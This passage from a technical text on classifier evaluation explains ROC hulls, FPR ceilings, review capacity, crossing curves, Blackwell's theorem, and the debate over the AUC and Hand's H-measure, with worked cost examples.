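The hull adds more area when the curve has larger dents. In an example with four positives and eight negatives, Flach and colleagues find an area of 0.75 under the curve and 0.84 under its hull. With so few cases, though, some dents are due to chance, and the threshold with the lowest cost on the validation data may not have the lowest cost on new data. Drummond and Holte point out that once someone has used measured TPRs and FPRs to choose a threshold, those measurements no longer give an unbiased estimate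 of its performance. An unbiased estimate requires fresh test data. The hull of a single curve shows which of its thresholds are worth keeping, and a hull over several models' curves shows which models are worth keeping.

### A ceiling on the false positive rate

In some deployments, the goal is to correctly identify as many positives as possible without exceeding a maximum FPR. Statisticians call this the Neyman-Pearson criterion, after the theory of hypothesis testing in which a researcher fixes the tolerable false positive rate and then minimises the miss rate. On a ROC plot, this maximum is a vertical line, and the operating point is where the line meets the hull.

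Mixing can help here. With a ceiling of 0.30, the classifier with the dented curve would reach a TPR of 0.60 at its middle threshold and 0.77 with the mixture. However, a hospital might reasonably reject mixing because two patients with identical scores may receive different decisions. It would then have to use the best single threshold under the ceiling.

A ceiling on the FPR removes the need to state a cost ratio, but it ignores the cost of false alarms below the limit. Suppose a manager allows model B an FPR of 5%. Using the whole allowance instead of stopping at the corner raises the TPR from 0.60 to 0.616. In the population of 1,000,000, this finds 162 more positives but adds 39,600 false alarms, or 245 for each extra positive. At a cost ratio of 20, the total cost rises from 89,900 to about 126,000. A team with even a rough idea of its costs should check whether the last part of the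 allowance is worth using.

This calculation also works in reverse, to show what a proposed threshold implies about costs. In the earlier mammography example, at 1% prevalence, the lower threshold found 15 more cancers but caused 2,970 more false alarms, so it is worthwhile only if missing a cancer is at least 198 times as bad as a false alarm. Doctors who cannot name a cost ratio unprompted may still be able to judge whether 198 is too high.

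### A fixed review capacity

If staff can review a share *q* of all cases, the flagged positives and flagged negatives together have to fit within that share:

$$\pi \cdot \text{TPR} + (1-\pi)\cdot \text{FPR} = q$$

A fixed-length review list corresponds to a downward-sloping straight line in ROC space, because each additional true positive takes a place that a false positive could have had. The operating point is where this line crosses the ROC curve. The line's slope is −(1 − π)/π, where π is the prevalence. At a prevalence of 1%, the slope is −99, so for rare positives the line is almost vertical and resembles an FPR ceiling.

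A capacity limit is still not the same as a limit on FPR, because the FPR at which the capacity line crosses the ROC curve depends on the model. Suppose staff can review 10,000 of the 1,000,000 cases. Both models must then operate partway along the first segment of their curves, where TPR is 60 times FPR for B and 4.5 times FPR for A. Substituting these ratios into the capacity equation gives the following.

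| | FPR | TPR | Positives on the list | False alarms on the list |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 0.97% | 0.043 | 435 | 9,565 |
| Model B | 0.63% | 0.377 | 3,774 | 6,226 |

Both lists are full, but B's contains more positives and therefore fewer false alarms. Comparing the models at the same FPR would mean comparing different workloads. At an FPR of 0.97%, B would flag about 15,400 cases, far more than the staff could review.

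A capacity limit also makes decisions depend on each other. Flores and colleagues distinguish decisions that a user can make case by case from those that share a fixed quota, such as the allocation of intensive care beds. Under a quota, whether a patient gets a bed depends on who else needs one, so the threshold is higher on busy days. Similarly, if the number of payments doubles and the review team stays the same size, *q* halves, and model B's TPR falls from 0.377 to 0.189. Provost and Fawcett note that changing only the number of cases can therefore change which classifier is best.

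The same capacity to respond to alerts can cover different shares of cases at different hospitals. *Early radiology reports and ECG machine measurements* (Ismukhamedova, Bakanova and colleagues, 2026) tested models that predict whether intensive care patients will die within 30 days. If staff could respond to alerts for 10% of patients, the alerts would cover 52% of the deaths in one hospital database but 34% in another. Catching 90% of the deaths would require flagging 37% of patients in the first database and 75% in the second. A hospital that used the first database's figures to plan staffing for that 90% target could get about twice as many alerts as it expected.

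Staff can sometimes review the uncertain cases instead of the highest scores. Kramár and colleagues also describe a system in which a small classifier decides the clear cases alone and passes those between two thresholds, about 8% of the total, to a large language model. Computing time is scarce there, so the system uses the larger model only on the uncertain cases, where a second opinion is most likely to change the decision.

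When a deployment has both costs and a capacity, the capacity is an upper limit on how many cases to flag. At a cost ratio of 1, model B should flag nothing, however many reviewers are free. But if reviewers are paid whether or not they have work, an extra false alarm costs less than it would if the team paid for each review, and the cost ratio should reflect that. In *Assessing the net benefit of machine learning models*, Singh, Shah and Vickers provide a method for calculating net benefit, the benefit of acting on true positives minus the harm of acting on false ones, when resources are limited.

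### Where the costs come from

Scores and true labels don't show how bad a missed tumour is, so costs have to come from the people who run the deployment or live with its results, and they often disagree. Flores and colleagues discuss prostate cancer screening, where a miss may lead to death and a false alarm may lead to unnecessary treatment that causes erectile dysfunction. Patients weigh these outcomes differently, so a single cost ratio for all of them is a simplification. The cost formula also assigns every miss the same cost, which is wrong for fraud, where missing a $5,000 payment is worse than missing a $5 one.

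Costs and prevalence also change over time. Provost and Fawcett write that in fraud detection, costs shift with staffing and reimbursement, and the amount of fraud changes from month to month. Analysts can account for this by recalculating their results under several assumptions. *A simulation-based evaluation of machine learning models for clinical decision support*, a study of programmes to prevent hospital readmissions, recalculates its results with staff costs halved and doubled.

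Whether the uncertainty matters depends on the curve. Provost and Fawcett consider a deployment with five negatives for every positive, where a false alarm costs between $10 and $20 and a miss between $200 and $250. The slope of the equal-cost lines then lies between 0.2 and 0.5. In their example, the same classifier is best throughout this range, and only its threshold needs fine-tuning. For model B, however, the range includes 0.40, the slope of its flatter segment. With 1,000 positives and 5,000 negatives, the costs at the two extremes are:

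| Cost of a false alarm | Cost of a miss | Run B at its corner | Flag everything |
|---|---|---|---|
| $10 | $250 | $100,500 | $50,000 |
| $20 | $200 | $81,000 | $100,000 |

A modest disagreement about costs thus determines whether B should flag 1% of the negatives or all of them. B should run at its corner throughout a wider range of slopes, from 0.5 to 3, but in Provost and Fawcett's example three different classifiers are each best in some part of that range.

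## How crossing ROC curves reverse the choice of model

AUC alone favors model A, which scores 0.850 against 0.795 for model B. But at an FPR of 1%, A catches 4.5% of the positives and B catches 60%. At an FPR of 20%, A catches 90% and B catches 68%. The curves cross at an FPR of about 14.55%, where both models catch 65%.

### Costs that favour B and costs that favour A

In the same 1,000,000 cases as before, 1% are positive and each false alarm costs 1. At the corner of its ROC curve, A misses 1,000 positives and raises 198,000 false alarms, while B, at its own corner, misses 4,000 and raises 9,900. The table shows the lowest-cost operating point for each model.

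| Cost ratio | Model A | Model B | Cheaper model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10,000 (flag nothing) | 10,000 (flag nothing) | Tie |
| 20 | 200,000 (flag nothing) | 89,900 (corner) | B |
| 62.7 | 260,700 (corner) | 260,700 (corner) | Tie |
| 200 | 398,000 (corner) | 809,900 (corner) | A |
| 1,000 | 990,000 (flag everything) | 990,000 (flag everything) | Tie |

At a cost ratio of 20, running A at its corner would cost 218,000, which is more than flagging nothing, so a team that chose A for its AUC would do just as well without a model. B would save that team 110,100. At a ratio of 200, B would cost about twice as much as A. The two costs are equal when 1,000*r* + 198,000 = 4,000*r* + 9,900, which gives *r* = 62.7, and A is the better choice above that ratio.

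A change in prevalence can also reverse which model is cheaper. If the cost ratio stays at 20, A becomes cheaper than B once more than about 3.1% of cases are positive. At 5%, A costs 290,000 and B costs 409,500. A fraud team that rightly chose B in a year with little fraud could find A cheaper when fraud becomes more common, even though the models and the cost of a missed fraud have not changed.

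Just below a cost ratio of 62.7, B at an FPR of 0.01 has the lowest expected cost. Just above it, A at an FPR of 0.20 does, so the best operating point skips the place where the curves cross. Drummond and Holte's *Explicitly Representing Expected Cost* explains that two models have the same expected cost when a single equal-cost line touches both of their hulls. Here that line joins the two operating points, and its slope of 0.30/0.19, or 1.58, corresponds to a cost ratio of 62.7 at 1% prevalence. The crossing is well below the line, so no combination of costs and prevalence makes it the best place to operate. Sending a random 71% of cases to A and the rest to B would give the same FPR as at the crossing, but a TPR of 0.81 instead of 0.65.

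If a team has to use one model under an FPR ceiling, the better choice changes at the crossing. With a ceiling of 10%, B catches 64% of the positives and A catches 45%. With a ceiling of 20%, A catches far more than B. The choice also depends on the crossing when review capacity is fixed. At the crossing, either model flags about 150,600 of the 1,000,000 cases, so B finds more positives if staff can review fewer cases than that, and A finds more if they can review more but not all.

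### Bell-shaped scores produce the same reversal

A and B have sharp corners to keep the arithmetic short, but the smooth curves that come from normally distributed scores cross as well. This is by far the most frequently used parametric model in the field, according to *Receiver Operating Characteristic (ROC) Curves*. Written with two parameters, *a* and *b*, the curve and its area are

$$\text{TPR} = \Phi\!\left(a + b\,\Phi^{-1}(\text{FPR})\right), \qquad \text{AUC} = \Phi\!\left(\frac{a}{\sqrt{1+b^2}}\right)$$

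where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution and Φ⁻¹ its inverse. *Comparison of Semiparametric, Parametric, and Nonparametric ROC Analysis for Continuous Diagnostic Tests* defines *a* as the gap between the two mean scores divided by the standard deviation of the positives, and *b* as the standard deviation of the negatives divided by that of the positives. When *b* is 1, both classes are equally spread out. When *b* is 0.5, the positives are twice as spread out as the negatives.

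Here are two such models with almost the same AUC.

| | Equal spread (*a* = 1.8, *b* = 1) | Wide positives (*a* = 1.4, *b* = 0.5) |
|---|---|---|
| AUC | 0.898 | 0.895 |
| TPR at 0.1% FPR | 0.10 | 0.44 |
| TPR at 1% FPR | 0.299 | 0.594 |
| TPR at 10% FPR | 0.70 | 0.78 |
| TPR at 21.2% FPR | 0.84 | 0.84 |
| TPR at 50% FPR | 0.96 | 0.92 |

The model with the slightly lower AUC catches twice as many positives at an FPR of 1%. If each model's scores are rescaled so that its negatives have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, an FPR of 1% requires a threshold of 2.33. In the equal-spread model, the positives average 1.8, so the typical positive falls below the threshold. In the other model, they average 2.8 with a standard deviation of 2, so more than half score above it. The wider spread also puts more positives at the bottom of the scale. About 8% of them score below the average negative,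 compared with 4% in the equal-spread model, so the equal-spread model has the higher TPR at high FPRs. A fraud detector might produce widely spread scores for positives if some frauds are blatant and others look just like ordinary payments.

At 1% prevalence and a cost ratio of 20, the equal-spread model has a total cost of about 136,000 for the 1,000,000 cases at its best threshold. The wide-positives model costs about 90,000, a third less. Above a cost ratio of roughly 167, the equal-spread model costs less.

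Any two normal-score curves with different values of *b* cross exactly once. Because Φ is strictly increasing, the two TPRs are equal only when a₁ + b₁z = a₂ + b₂z, where *z* = Φ⁻¹(FPR). Each side of this equation is a straight line in *z*, and the lines have different slopes, so they meet at one value of *z*. In the example, 1.8 + *z* equals 1.4 + 0.5*z* at *z* = −0.8, which is an FPR of 0.212. Different curves with the same *b* never cross, but two models will rarely have exactly the same ratio of spreads.

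Some of these crossings are too far out to observe. A model with *a* = 2.5 and *b* = 0.9 and another with *a* = 1.5 and *b* = 1 cross at *z* = 10, where the FPR differs from 1 by less than one part in a sextillion, so for practical purposes the first model is better everywhere. Normal-score curves are also concave only when *b* is 1. Otherwise, part of the curve near one end dips below the diagonal in a "hook". *Determining Roe and Metz model parameters* cites evidence that such hooks don't appear when analysts fit curves to reliable data, which suggests that they are an artefact of assuming normal scores. A crossing inside a hook would therefore be suspect, but the wide-positives curve has its crossing at an FPR of 0.212 and falls below the diagonal only at FPRs above 0.997.

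Classifiers with equal AUCs can also perform very differently at the same FPR. The machine learning textbook *Patterns, predictions, and actions* (2021) plots two ROC curves with the same AUC. If the FPR has to stay below 10%, one can reach a TPR of 80% and the other only 50%. *Four overlooked errors in ROC analysis* describes two scores calculated from electrocardiograms that both had an AUC of 0.74, but one did better at low FPRs and the other at high ones.

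### Why a single number cannot settle the choice

A different summary of the curve might rank B above A, but that ranking would be wrong wherever A is better. Every number that stays the same when the operating condition changes has this problem.

Suppose one model's hull is higher than another's at some FPR. Because the lower hull is concave, none of it rises above a straight line that touches it at that FPR, but the first model has a point that does. Some combination of prevalence and cost ratio produces equal-cost lines with the same slope as this line. Under that combination, the first model has a strictly lower expected cost than the second can achieve at any threshold.

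Either A or B can have the lower cost, depending on the cost ratio. At an FPR of 0.20, B's hull has a slope of 0.404, which at 1% prevalence implies a cost ratio of about 245. At that ratio, A costs 443,000 and B costs 990,000. At an FPR of 0.01, A's hull has a slope of 4.5, which implies a cost ratio of 22. At that ratio, A costs 220,000 and B costs 97,900.

If the ROC convex hulls of models A and B are each strictly higher somewhere, each model is strictly better under some condition. A metric that ignores the condition can rank either model first or tie them. Ranking A first misleads a team whose costs favour B, and vice versa. A tie implies that the choice doesn't matter, which is wrong for both teams.

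Provost and Fawcett give an example of two models with the same AUC, 0.70. Each ranks 100 cases, half of them positive. The first model puts 20 of the positives at the top and orders the rest at random. The second puts 20 of the negatives at the bottom and orders the rest at random. If staff will act on the top 20 cases, the first model is better, because all 20 are positive, compared with an average of 12.5 for the second. If they will act on the top 80, the second is better, because those cases include all 50 positives, compared with an average of 42.5 for the first. The models are equally good only if staff act on exactly 50 cases.

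According to Drummond and Holte, the difficulty arises because a binary classifier can make two kinds of error in any combination. Its performance at a threshold is a pair of numbers, and a single score has to rank those pairs in one order. They stress that this problem affects accuracy and every other scalar measure as much as the AUC. Provost and Fawcett agree that the same criticism applies to any single-number metric. A more sophisticated formula wouldn't help, nor would averaging several metrics, since the average is still one number.

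Adams and Hand warned in 1999, in a passage that Drummond and Holte quote, that when two ROC curves cross, each classifier is superior for some values of the cost ratio. They called a measure that averages over all cost ratios "worthless" when a team knows only which side of the crossing its own ratio falls on. The team with a cost ratio of 20 could choose B even if it knew just that the ratio was between 5 and 50, but A would still have the higher AUC.

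### Dominance

The conflict disappears when one curve dominates another, meaning that its TPR is at least as high at every FPR and higher at some. The dominating model has the larger AUC and does at least as well on every measure that rises with TPR and falls with FPR, including accuracy and precision, so AUC ranks the two models correctly.

The AUC is therefore of some use, because if A has the higher AUC, B can't dominate A. But a higher AUC doesn't show that A dominates B. *Does the evaluation stand up to evaluation?* (2023) reaches the same conclusion using the principle of maximum expected utility. A classifier whose curve is completely above another's must yield a higher utility, but when the curves cross, the one with the larger area may yield a lower utility.

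To compare classifiers on expected cost, we have to compare their hulls. The earlier classifier with a dent in its curve had thresholds at (0.10, 0.50), (0.30, 0.60) and (0.40, 0.90). Suppose a rival has a single useful threshold at (0.30, 0.70). The curves cross, because the rival is higher at an FPR of 0.30, but the rival's hull is below the first classifier's everywhere between the two corners of the plot. No combination of costs and prevalence therefore favours the rival. It could still be the better choice for a hospital that has an FPR ceiling of 0.30 and won't mix thresholds at random, since it would catch 70% of the positives instead of 60%.

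### Blackwell's comparison of experiments

A theorem from mathematical statistics shows that comparing ROC curves also covers decisions with more options than flagging or not flagging. For example, a doctor may be able to treat a patient now, order a biopsy or send the patient home, and each option has its own consequences for the sick and the healthy.

Blackwell (1951), in *Comparison of Experiments*, studied when one source of information is better than another for every purpose. He used "experiment" to mean any observation whose probabilities depend on an unknown state of the world. For a classifier, the state is the case's true class and the observation is its score. A decision problem is a set of actions, each with a loss for every state. Following earlier work by Bohnenblust, Shapley and Sherman, Blackwell called one experiment more informative than another if, in every decision problem,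 any expected losses achievable with the second are also achievable with the first.

With two classes, a model that is at least as good as another at every flag-or-ignore threshold is at least as good in every decision problem, however many actions there are. For each action, the expected loss is a straight line when plotted against the probability that the case is positive. Someone who always picks the best action follows the lowest of these lines, which together form a concave curve with kinks where the best action changes. Blackwell shows that any such curve can be built up, as closely as one likes, from a straight line and simple pieces with one kink each. Each piece represents a decision between two actions with one probability threshold, so a model that does at least as well at every threshold also does at least as well on the full curve.

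With two classes, one model's hull is at least as high as another's at every FPR if and only if its expected loss is at least as low in every decision problem. Torgersen's *Monotone Likelihood, Powerfunction Diagrams and Selection* shows why the hulls are enough to compare the models. The concave ROC curve, which gives the highest achievable TPR at each FPR, captures everything about a two-class experiment that matters for decisions.

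Blackwell also proved that, with two classes, adding random noise to a more informative experiment can reproduce a less informative one. Suppose model C sorts cases into two bands, with its corner at (0.05, 0.50). B dominates C. Someone with B's output could reproduce C by keeping each case from B's upper band there with probability 0.805 and moving each case from the lower band up with probability 0.042. The new upper band would contain 50% of the positives and 5% of the negatives, as C's does. Since C is equivalent to B with noise added, nobody can gain by replacing B with C.

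The same calculation fails for A and B. Imitating B with A's output would require a negative probability, and imitating A with B's output would require a probability above 1, so each model contains information that the other lacks.

In 1951, Blackwell didn't know whether being more useful than another classifier still means being able to imitate it when there are more than two classes. In 1953 he proved that it does, and QuantEcon's *Blackwell’s Theorem on Comparing Experiments* sets out the general result. ROC curves are harder to extend because, as Provost and Fawcett note, the number of dimensions in the plot grows with the square of the number of classes.

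*Is This Predictor More Informative than Another?* (2025) uses Blackwell's order to compare perfectly calibrated predictors and points out that the order is only partial, so many pairs of predictors cannot be ranked. *Miscalibrated AI improves human calibration* (2026), a study of how people learn to make medical classifications with AI assistance, likewise notes that when neither of two sets of beliefs dominates the other, different intervention thresholds may favour different systems. It treats the lack of a context-free ranking as the correct conclusion, not as a weakness of the method.

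Dominance doesn't protect against a badly chosen threshold, because Blackwell's result assumes that people make the best possible use of each score. The result also compares the models only as alternatives. A dominated model may still be worth adding to the dominating one, because ROC curves don't show whether two models miss the same cases. Blackwell proves that the more informative model stays more informative when each is combined with a separate source of information, provided that source is independent of both models within each class. This guarantee wouldn't apply to a blood test that picks up the same advanced tumours as a scan, because the two are not independent among patients with cancer.

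### When a crossing does not matter

The argument rules out a single number that is right for every condition, but not one that is right for a specific condition. Expected cost at 1% prevalence and a cost ratio of 20 correctly ranks B first for a team in that position, and TPR at an FPR of 1% is the right number for a team with a hard 1% FPR ceiling. These numbers would mislead a team with a cost ratio of 200 or an FPR ceiling of 20%, but they aren't meant for those cases.

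A crossing matters only if it falls within the range of conditions the deployment will meet. At 1% prevalence, B has the lower expected cost for every cost ratio from 1.65 to 62.7, and A for every ratio from 62.7 to 792. Outside those ranges, both models do best by flagging nothing or everything, so the choice between them makes no difference. A team that is sure its ratio lies between 100 and 500 should choose A, which also has the higher AUC, despite B's large lead at low FPRs.

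The argument doesn't establish how far apart the hulls are, so choosing the wrong model may do little harm. If two curves cross five times but never differ by more than half a percentage point of TPR, a team has little reason to worry about which model it picks.

### How often curves cross

*The Case Against Accuracy Estimation for Comparing Induction Algorithms* (Provost, Fawcett and Kohavi, 1998) compared classifiers on ten datasets from a public repository. Each dataset had at least 250 cases, and a decision tree's accuracy on it was below 95%. The classifiers were a decision tree, a bagged set of trees (many trees that vote), naive Bayes and several versions of a nearest-neighbour method. Vehicle was the only dataset on which one classifier, the bagged trees, dominated all the others.

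For four of the datasets, Provost and Fawcett's later paper shows which model had the lowest expected cost at each slope of the equal-cost lines. On Road, naive Bayes was best below a slope of 0.38 and the bagged trees were best above it. On CRX, a credit dataset, the best choice switched between the same two models three times as the slope rose. On Satimage, four different models were each best at some slopes. The paper also cites a 1997 study by Bradley that compared six learning algorithms on six medical datasets and found no dominating classifier on any of them.

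These counts show that one model rarely dominated all the others, but they don't give the chance that two particular curves cross. With half a dozen models, the dominating one has to beat all the others along the whole curve, and every extra model makes that harder. Two of the nine datasets with no dominating model, Adult and Waveform-21, came very close to having one, according to Provost and Fawcett. Noise in the measured curves also adds crossings, since two models with identical true curves will usually appear to cross on a finite test set. This probably matters most for their finding that very few of the 100 individual test runs had a dominating classifier, because each run used only a tenth of the data for testing.

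The counts are also old, and the models in them are simple by current standards. Hand still relied on the 1998 figure in 2009, but he added a reason to expect crossings that doesn't depend on the type of model. Developers usually improve a classifier in small steps and compare each version with the last. The two versions have similar curves, so one is unlikely to have the higher TPR at every FPR. By the same reasoning, many of these crossings will be between curves that are close together, where the wrong choice does little harm. The more harmful reversals are more likely between models that are strong at different ends of the curve, as A and B are.

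## The cost assumptions inside the AUC

In 2009, Hand argued that the AUC is an inconsistent way to average performance over many deployments. If each model always runs at the best threshold for the costs it faces, the AUC amounts to an average of the resulting losses, but the weights on the possible costs differ from one model to the next. A gap in AUC between two models may therefore come partly from the difference in weights.

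### From the AUC to an average loss

The argument uses the cost share *c*, the miss's share of the two error costs combined. If both errors cost the same, *c* is 0.5, and if a miss costs 19 times as much as a false alarm, *c* is 0.95. With the two costs scaled to add up to 1, the earlier formula for the expected cost per case at threshold *t* becomes

$$L(c,t) = c\,\pi\,(1-\text{TPR}(t)) + (1-c)(1-\pi)\,\text{FPR}(t)$$

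Each value of *c* has a best threshold, which we can call *T*. Lowering the threshold slightly below *T* catches a few more positives and raises a few more false alarms, and at the best threshold the gain and the cost are equal. With f₊ and f₋ as the densities of the positives' and negatives' scores, that means *c*πf₊(*T*) = (1 − *c*)(1 − π)f₋(*T*). Solving for *c* gives

$$c(T) = \frac{(1-\pi)\,f_-(T)}{f(T)}, \qquad f(T) = \pi f_+(T) + (1-\pi) f_-(T)$$

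The fraction is the probability that a case with score *T* is negative. This matches the earlier rule for calibrated probabilities, that a case is worth flagging when its probability of being positive exceeds 1 − *c*. Every threshold is therefore the best one for a particular cost share, and the model's score distributions determine that share.

Since people often don't know *c* when they compare models, they might average the minimum loss over a range of values. Hand looks at what happens with one specific average. Pick a case at random from the whole population, use its score as *T*, and charge the model the loss at the cost share for which *T* is best. The density of these thresholds is f, the mixture of the two classes' scores, so the average loss is

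$$\int \left[\,c(T)\,\pi\,(1-\text{TPR}(T)) + (1-c(T))(1-\pi)\,\text{FPR}(T)\right] f(T)\,dT$$

By the formula for *c*(*T*), the product *c*(*T*)f(*T*) is (1 − π)f₋(*T*), and (1 − *c*(*T*))f(*T*) is πf₊(*T*). Substituting both turns the average into

$$\pi(1-\pi)\int \left[(1-\text{TPR}(T))\,f_-(T) + \text{FPR}(T)\,f_+(T)\right] dT = 2\pi(1-\pi)(1-\text{AUC})$$

The two terms in the integral are equal because each is the probability that a random negative outscores a random positive, which is 1 − AUC. The first averages, over all negatives, the share of positives that score below each one. The second averages, over all positives, the share of negatives that score above each one.

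On a given population, π is the same for every model, so ranking models by AUC is the same as ranking them by this average loss. But f is the distribution of the model's own scores, and the link between *T* and *c* also depends on the model, so the AUC weights the cost shares differently for different models. Hand calls this absurd, because the harm of a missed fraud relative to a false alarm depends on the bank's business, not on whether the bank uses logistic regression or a decision tree. He compares using the AUC to measuring one person's height in inches and another's in centimetres, then deciding who is taller from the numbers alone.

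The derivation assumes a concave ROC curve, so Hand uses the convex hull for curves that aren't concave. Flach and colleagues point out that his result then strictly applies to the area under the hull. Hand and Anagnostopoulos acknowledge in *Notes on the H-measure of classifier performance* (2021) that Hilden had noticed the underlying problem in 1991, in work they hadn't known about.

### The implied costs for models A and B

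Models A and B each sort cases into two bands, so the AUC gives weight to only two cost shares for each model. A band's weight is the share of all cases that fall in it, and its cost share is the proportion of those cases that are negative. A's upper band holds 90% of the positives and 20% of the negatives. If the classes are equal in size, that band has a weight of 55% and a cost share of 0.20/1.10, or 18.2%.

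| | Weight | Cost share *c* | Cost ratio (miss to false alarm) | Minimum loss | Weight × loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, upper band | 0.55 | 0.182 | 0.22 | 0.0909 | 0.0500 |
| A, lower band | 0.45 | 0.889 | 8 | 0.0556 | 0.0250 |
| B, upper band | 0.305 | 0.016 | 0.017 | 0.0082 | 0.0025 |
| B, lower band | 0.695 | 0.712 | 2.5 | 0.1439 | 0.1000 |

The weighted losses add up to 0.075 for A and 0.1025 for B. With equal classes, 2π(1 − π) is one half, so each total is half of 1 − AUC, which is 0.15 for A and 0.205 for B.

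In this reading, the AUC weights A's errors partly as if a false alarm were 4.5 times as bad as a miss and partly as if a miss were 8 times as bad as a false alarm. It weights B's errors partly as if a false alarm were 60 times as bad as a miss and partly as if a miss were 2.5 times as bad as a false alarm. No bank would use different weights for each model when comparing two fraud models. Applying each set of weights to both models shows how much the comparison depends on them.

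| | Loss of A | Loss of B | Better model |
|---|---|---|---|
| With A's weights | 0.075 | 0.047 | B |
| With B's weights | 0.047 | 0.1025 | A |

Either set of weights favours the other model when it is applied to both models. Comparing AUCs, however, means comparing the 0.075 in the first row with the 0.1025 in the second, which use different weights.

Each model does badly under its own weights because of where those weights fall. A's weights fall on only two cost shares, 0.182 and 0.889. At the first, running A at its corner costs exactly as much as flagging nothing, and at the second it costs as much as flagging everything. A is therefore no better than a trivial policy at either cost share, and no other model can do worse at its best threshold. Smooth curves spread the weight over a continuous range of costs, so the effect is less extreme, but the range and the weights still change with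 the model.

Prevalence also changes the implied costs. If 1% of cases are positive, A has 21% of its weight at a cost ratio of 22 and 79% at a ratio of 792, while B has over 98% of its weight at a ratio of 245, where a team might as well flag every case.

### The H-measure

Hand's remedy is to choose the weights on *c* first and use them for every model. His H-measure is

$$H = 1 - \frac{\int L_{\min}(c)\,w(c)\,dc}{\int L_0(c)\,w(c)\,dc}$$

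Here L_min(*c*) is the model's loss at its best threshold for *c*, L₀(*c*) is the loss of the trivial policy with the lower loss, and *w* is the chosen weighting. H is 0 for a useless score and 1 for perfect separation. Hand and Anagnostopoulos interpret H as the fraction by which the model reduces the expected minimum loss, compared with a score that doesn't separate the classes.

Ideally, the people who know the deployment would supply *w*. Hand also wanted a default that all researchers could share. He rejected equal weights for all values of *c* because extreme values would count as much as moderate ones. He proposed the Beta(2,2) distribution, *w*(*c*) = 6*c*(1 − *c*), which peaks at equal costs and falls to zero at both ends. He admitted that this choice is arbitrary, and recommended that researchers who have their own weights also report H with the default.

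H and AUC can disagree. In one of Hand's artificial examples, three ROC curves have AUCs of 0.50, 0.75 and 0.75, but their H values are 0.348, 0.293 and 0.286, so the curve with the lowest AUC has the highest H. Part of the reason is that this curve has a large dent, which H ignores by using only the best thresholds. The dent doesn't explain everything, because the H values differ even though the area under each curve's hull is 0.75. Although the second and third curves have the same AUC, the weight it implies on the two errors being equally costly is about 0.7 for the second and zero for the third.

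His real-data example uses a small dataset of bank customers labelled as good or bad risks. One logistic regression predicts the label from age, number of children, other dependents and whether the customer has a phone. Another uses the value of the customer's home, the outstanding mortgage balance, and spending on housing, loans, hire purchase and credit cards. The first has an AUC of 0.567 and an H of 0.038, and the second has an AUC of 0.591 and an H of 0.035, so the second is better by AUC and the first is better by H. But both models are very weak, since each reduces the loss of a trivial policy by less than 4%, and a gap of 0.003 in H on a small dataset could easily be due to chance. The example shows that the rankings can differ on real data, but not that the bank would lose money by following the AUC.

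Researchers with rare positives soon found the default unsuitable. Hand and Anagnostopoulos (2012), in *A better Beta for the H measure of classification performance*, mention two who had written to them, one with 2.4% of cases in the smaller class and the other with 0.032%. If a miss costs no more than a false alarm in such data, ignoring the rare class altogether loses very little, so people who build a detector for it presumably consider a miss much worse. The paper therefore moves the peak of the weighting to the point where missing every positive would cost as much in total as flagging every negative. At 1% prevalence, that is a cost ratio of 99. In terms of the miss's cost share, the new default is Beta(2 − π, 1 + π). (The paper defines *c* as the false alarm's share, so its parameters appear in the opposite order. It also states that the formula becomes Beta(2,2) for balanced classes,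 but it gives Beta(1.5, 1.5).)

*The H-Measure and Other Scalar Classification Performance Metrics* (Anagnostopoulos and Hand, 2019) documents an R package that has this default built in. The package can also plot the cost weights that the AUC implies for each classifier, so a team can check how much the weights differ between its own models.

Most of the new weighting lies far from its peak. At 1% prevalence, the peak is at a cost ratio of 99, but only about 2% of the weight falls above that ratio. More than half falls on ratios below 3, and about a quarter on ratios below 1, where a false alarm is worse than a miss. The original Beta(2,2) suits a fraud team even less, with less than 1% of its weight on ratios above 20. Flores and colleagues criticise the H-measure along these lines. They call its intuition opaque and note that even equal weights on *c* concentrate near equal costs on a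 log-odds scale. For instance, equal weights place 82% of the total on cost ratios between 1/10 and 10. They would rather users state an explicit interval of thresholds.

For models A and B, the H-measure reverses its ranking when prevalence changes.

| | H of A | H of B |
|---|---|---|
| Equal classes, Beta(2,2) | 0.54 | 0.43 |
| 1% positive, Beta(2,2) | 0.003 | 0.14 |
| 1% positive, later default | 0.04 | 0.29 |

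At 1% prevalence, B starts to beat the trivial policies at a cost ratio of 1.65, while A beats them only at ratios above 22. Both defaults put little weight on ratios that high, so H ranks B first. That ranking is right for a team with a cost ratio of 20 but wrong for a team with a ratio of 200, which should choose A.

Hand considers this dependence on prevalence necessary, because the loss itself depends on prevalence. Flach and colleagues disagree. Cost and prevalence can be combined into one quantity, which they call skew:

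$$z = \frac{c\,\pi}{c\,\pi + (1-c)(1-\pi)}$$

Averaging the minimum loss evenly over skew gives the area under a cost curve, an existing plot of a classifier's loss against the operating condition. This area does not depend on prevalence. They describe H as a variation on it that averages over cost shares instead of skew and uses Beta(2,2) weights instead of equal ones, and they find neither change better justified than the original choice.

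### Thresholds set at the scores of random cases

Flach and colleagues also defend the AUC itself. They accept Hand's algebra but reject his assumption that each model runs at the best threshold for the costs it faces. In their version, someone picks a case at random and uses its score as the threshold, without considering costs. The cost share is drawn separately, with all values from 0 to 1 equally likely, so the distribution of costs is the same for every model.

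Because the threshold has nothing to do with *c*, only the average cost of each error matters, and both averages are one half. The expected loss is therefore half the average error rate. Hernández-Orallo, Flach and Ferri (2018), in *Threshold Choice Methods*, explain how the AUC comes in. If the case that sets the threshold is positive, half of the positives score above it on average, along with a share 1 − AUC of the negatives. If it is negative, a share AUC of the positives and half of the negatives score above it. Combining the two possibilities in proportion to their prevalence gives

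$$\text{expected loss} = \pi(1-\pi)(1-\text{AUC}) + \frac{\pi^2 + (1-\pi)^2}{4}$$

(In the original papers, the two costs add up to 2, so the losses are twice as large.) The second term depends only on prevalence, so a higher AUC always means a lower expected loss, and the formula is the same for every model. Cost distributions other than equal weights on *c* also give a loss that is linear in the AUC, according to a remark that the later paper credits to Hand.

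This consistency comes with a large loss from bad thresholds. With equal classes, the expected loss is 0.1625 for A and 0.176 for B. Flagging everything when misses are the worse error, and nothing otherwise, requires no model and has an expected loss of 0.125. If thresholds are taken from random cases, even a model that separates the classes perfectly only matches that figure, because many of the thresholds fall in the middle of a class. Flach and colleagues acknowledge that suboptimal thresholds harm a perfect ranker, and that including them halves the AUC's influence on the loss.

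The seven-case classifier from earlier shows the same thing. Averaging the FPR and the miss rate gives an error rate that treats the classes as equal in size. At a threshold of 0.35, this rate is 0.125. Over all eight thresholds in the table, including the one that flags every case and the one that flags none, it averages 0.318.

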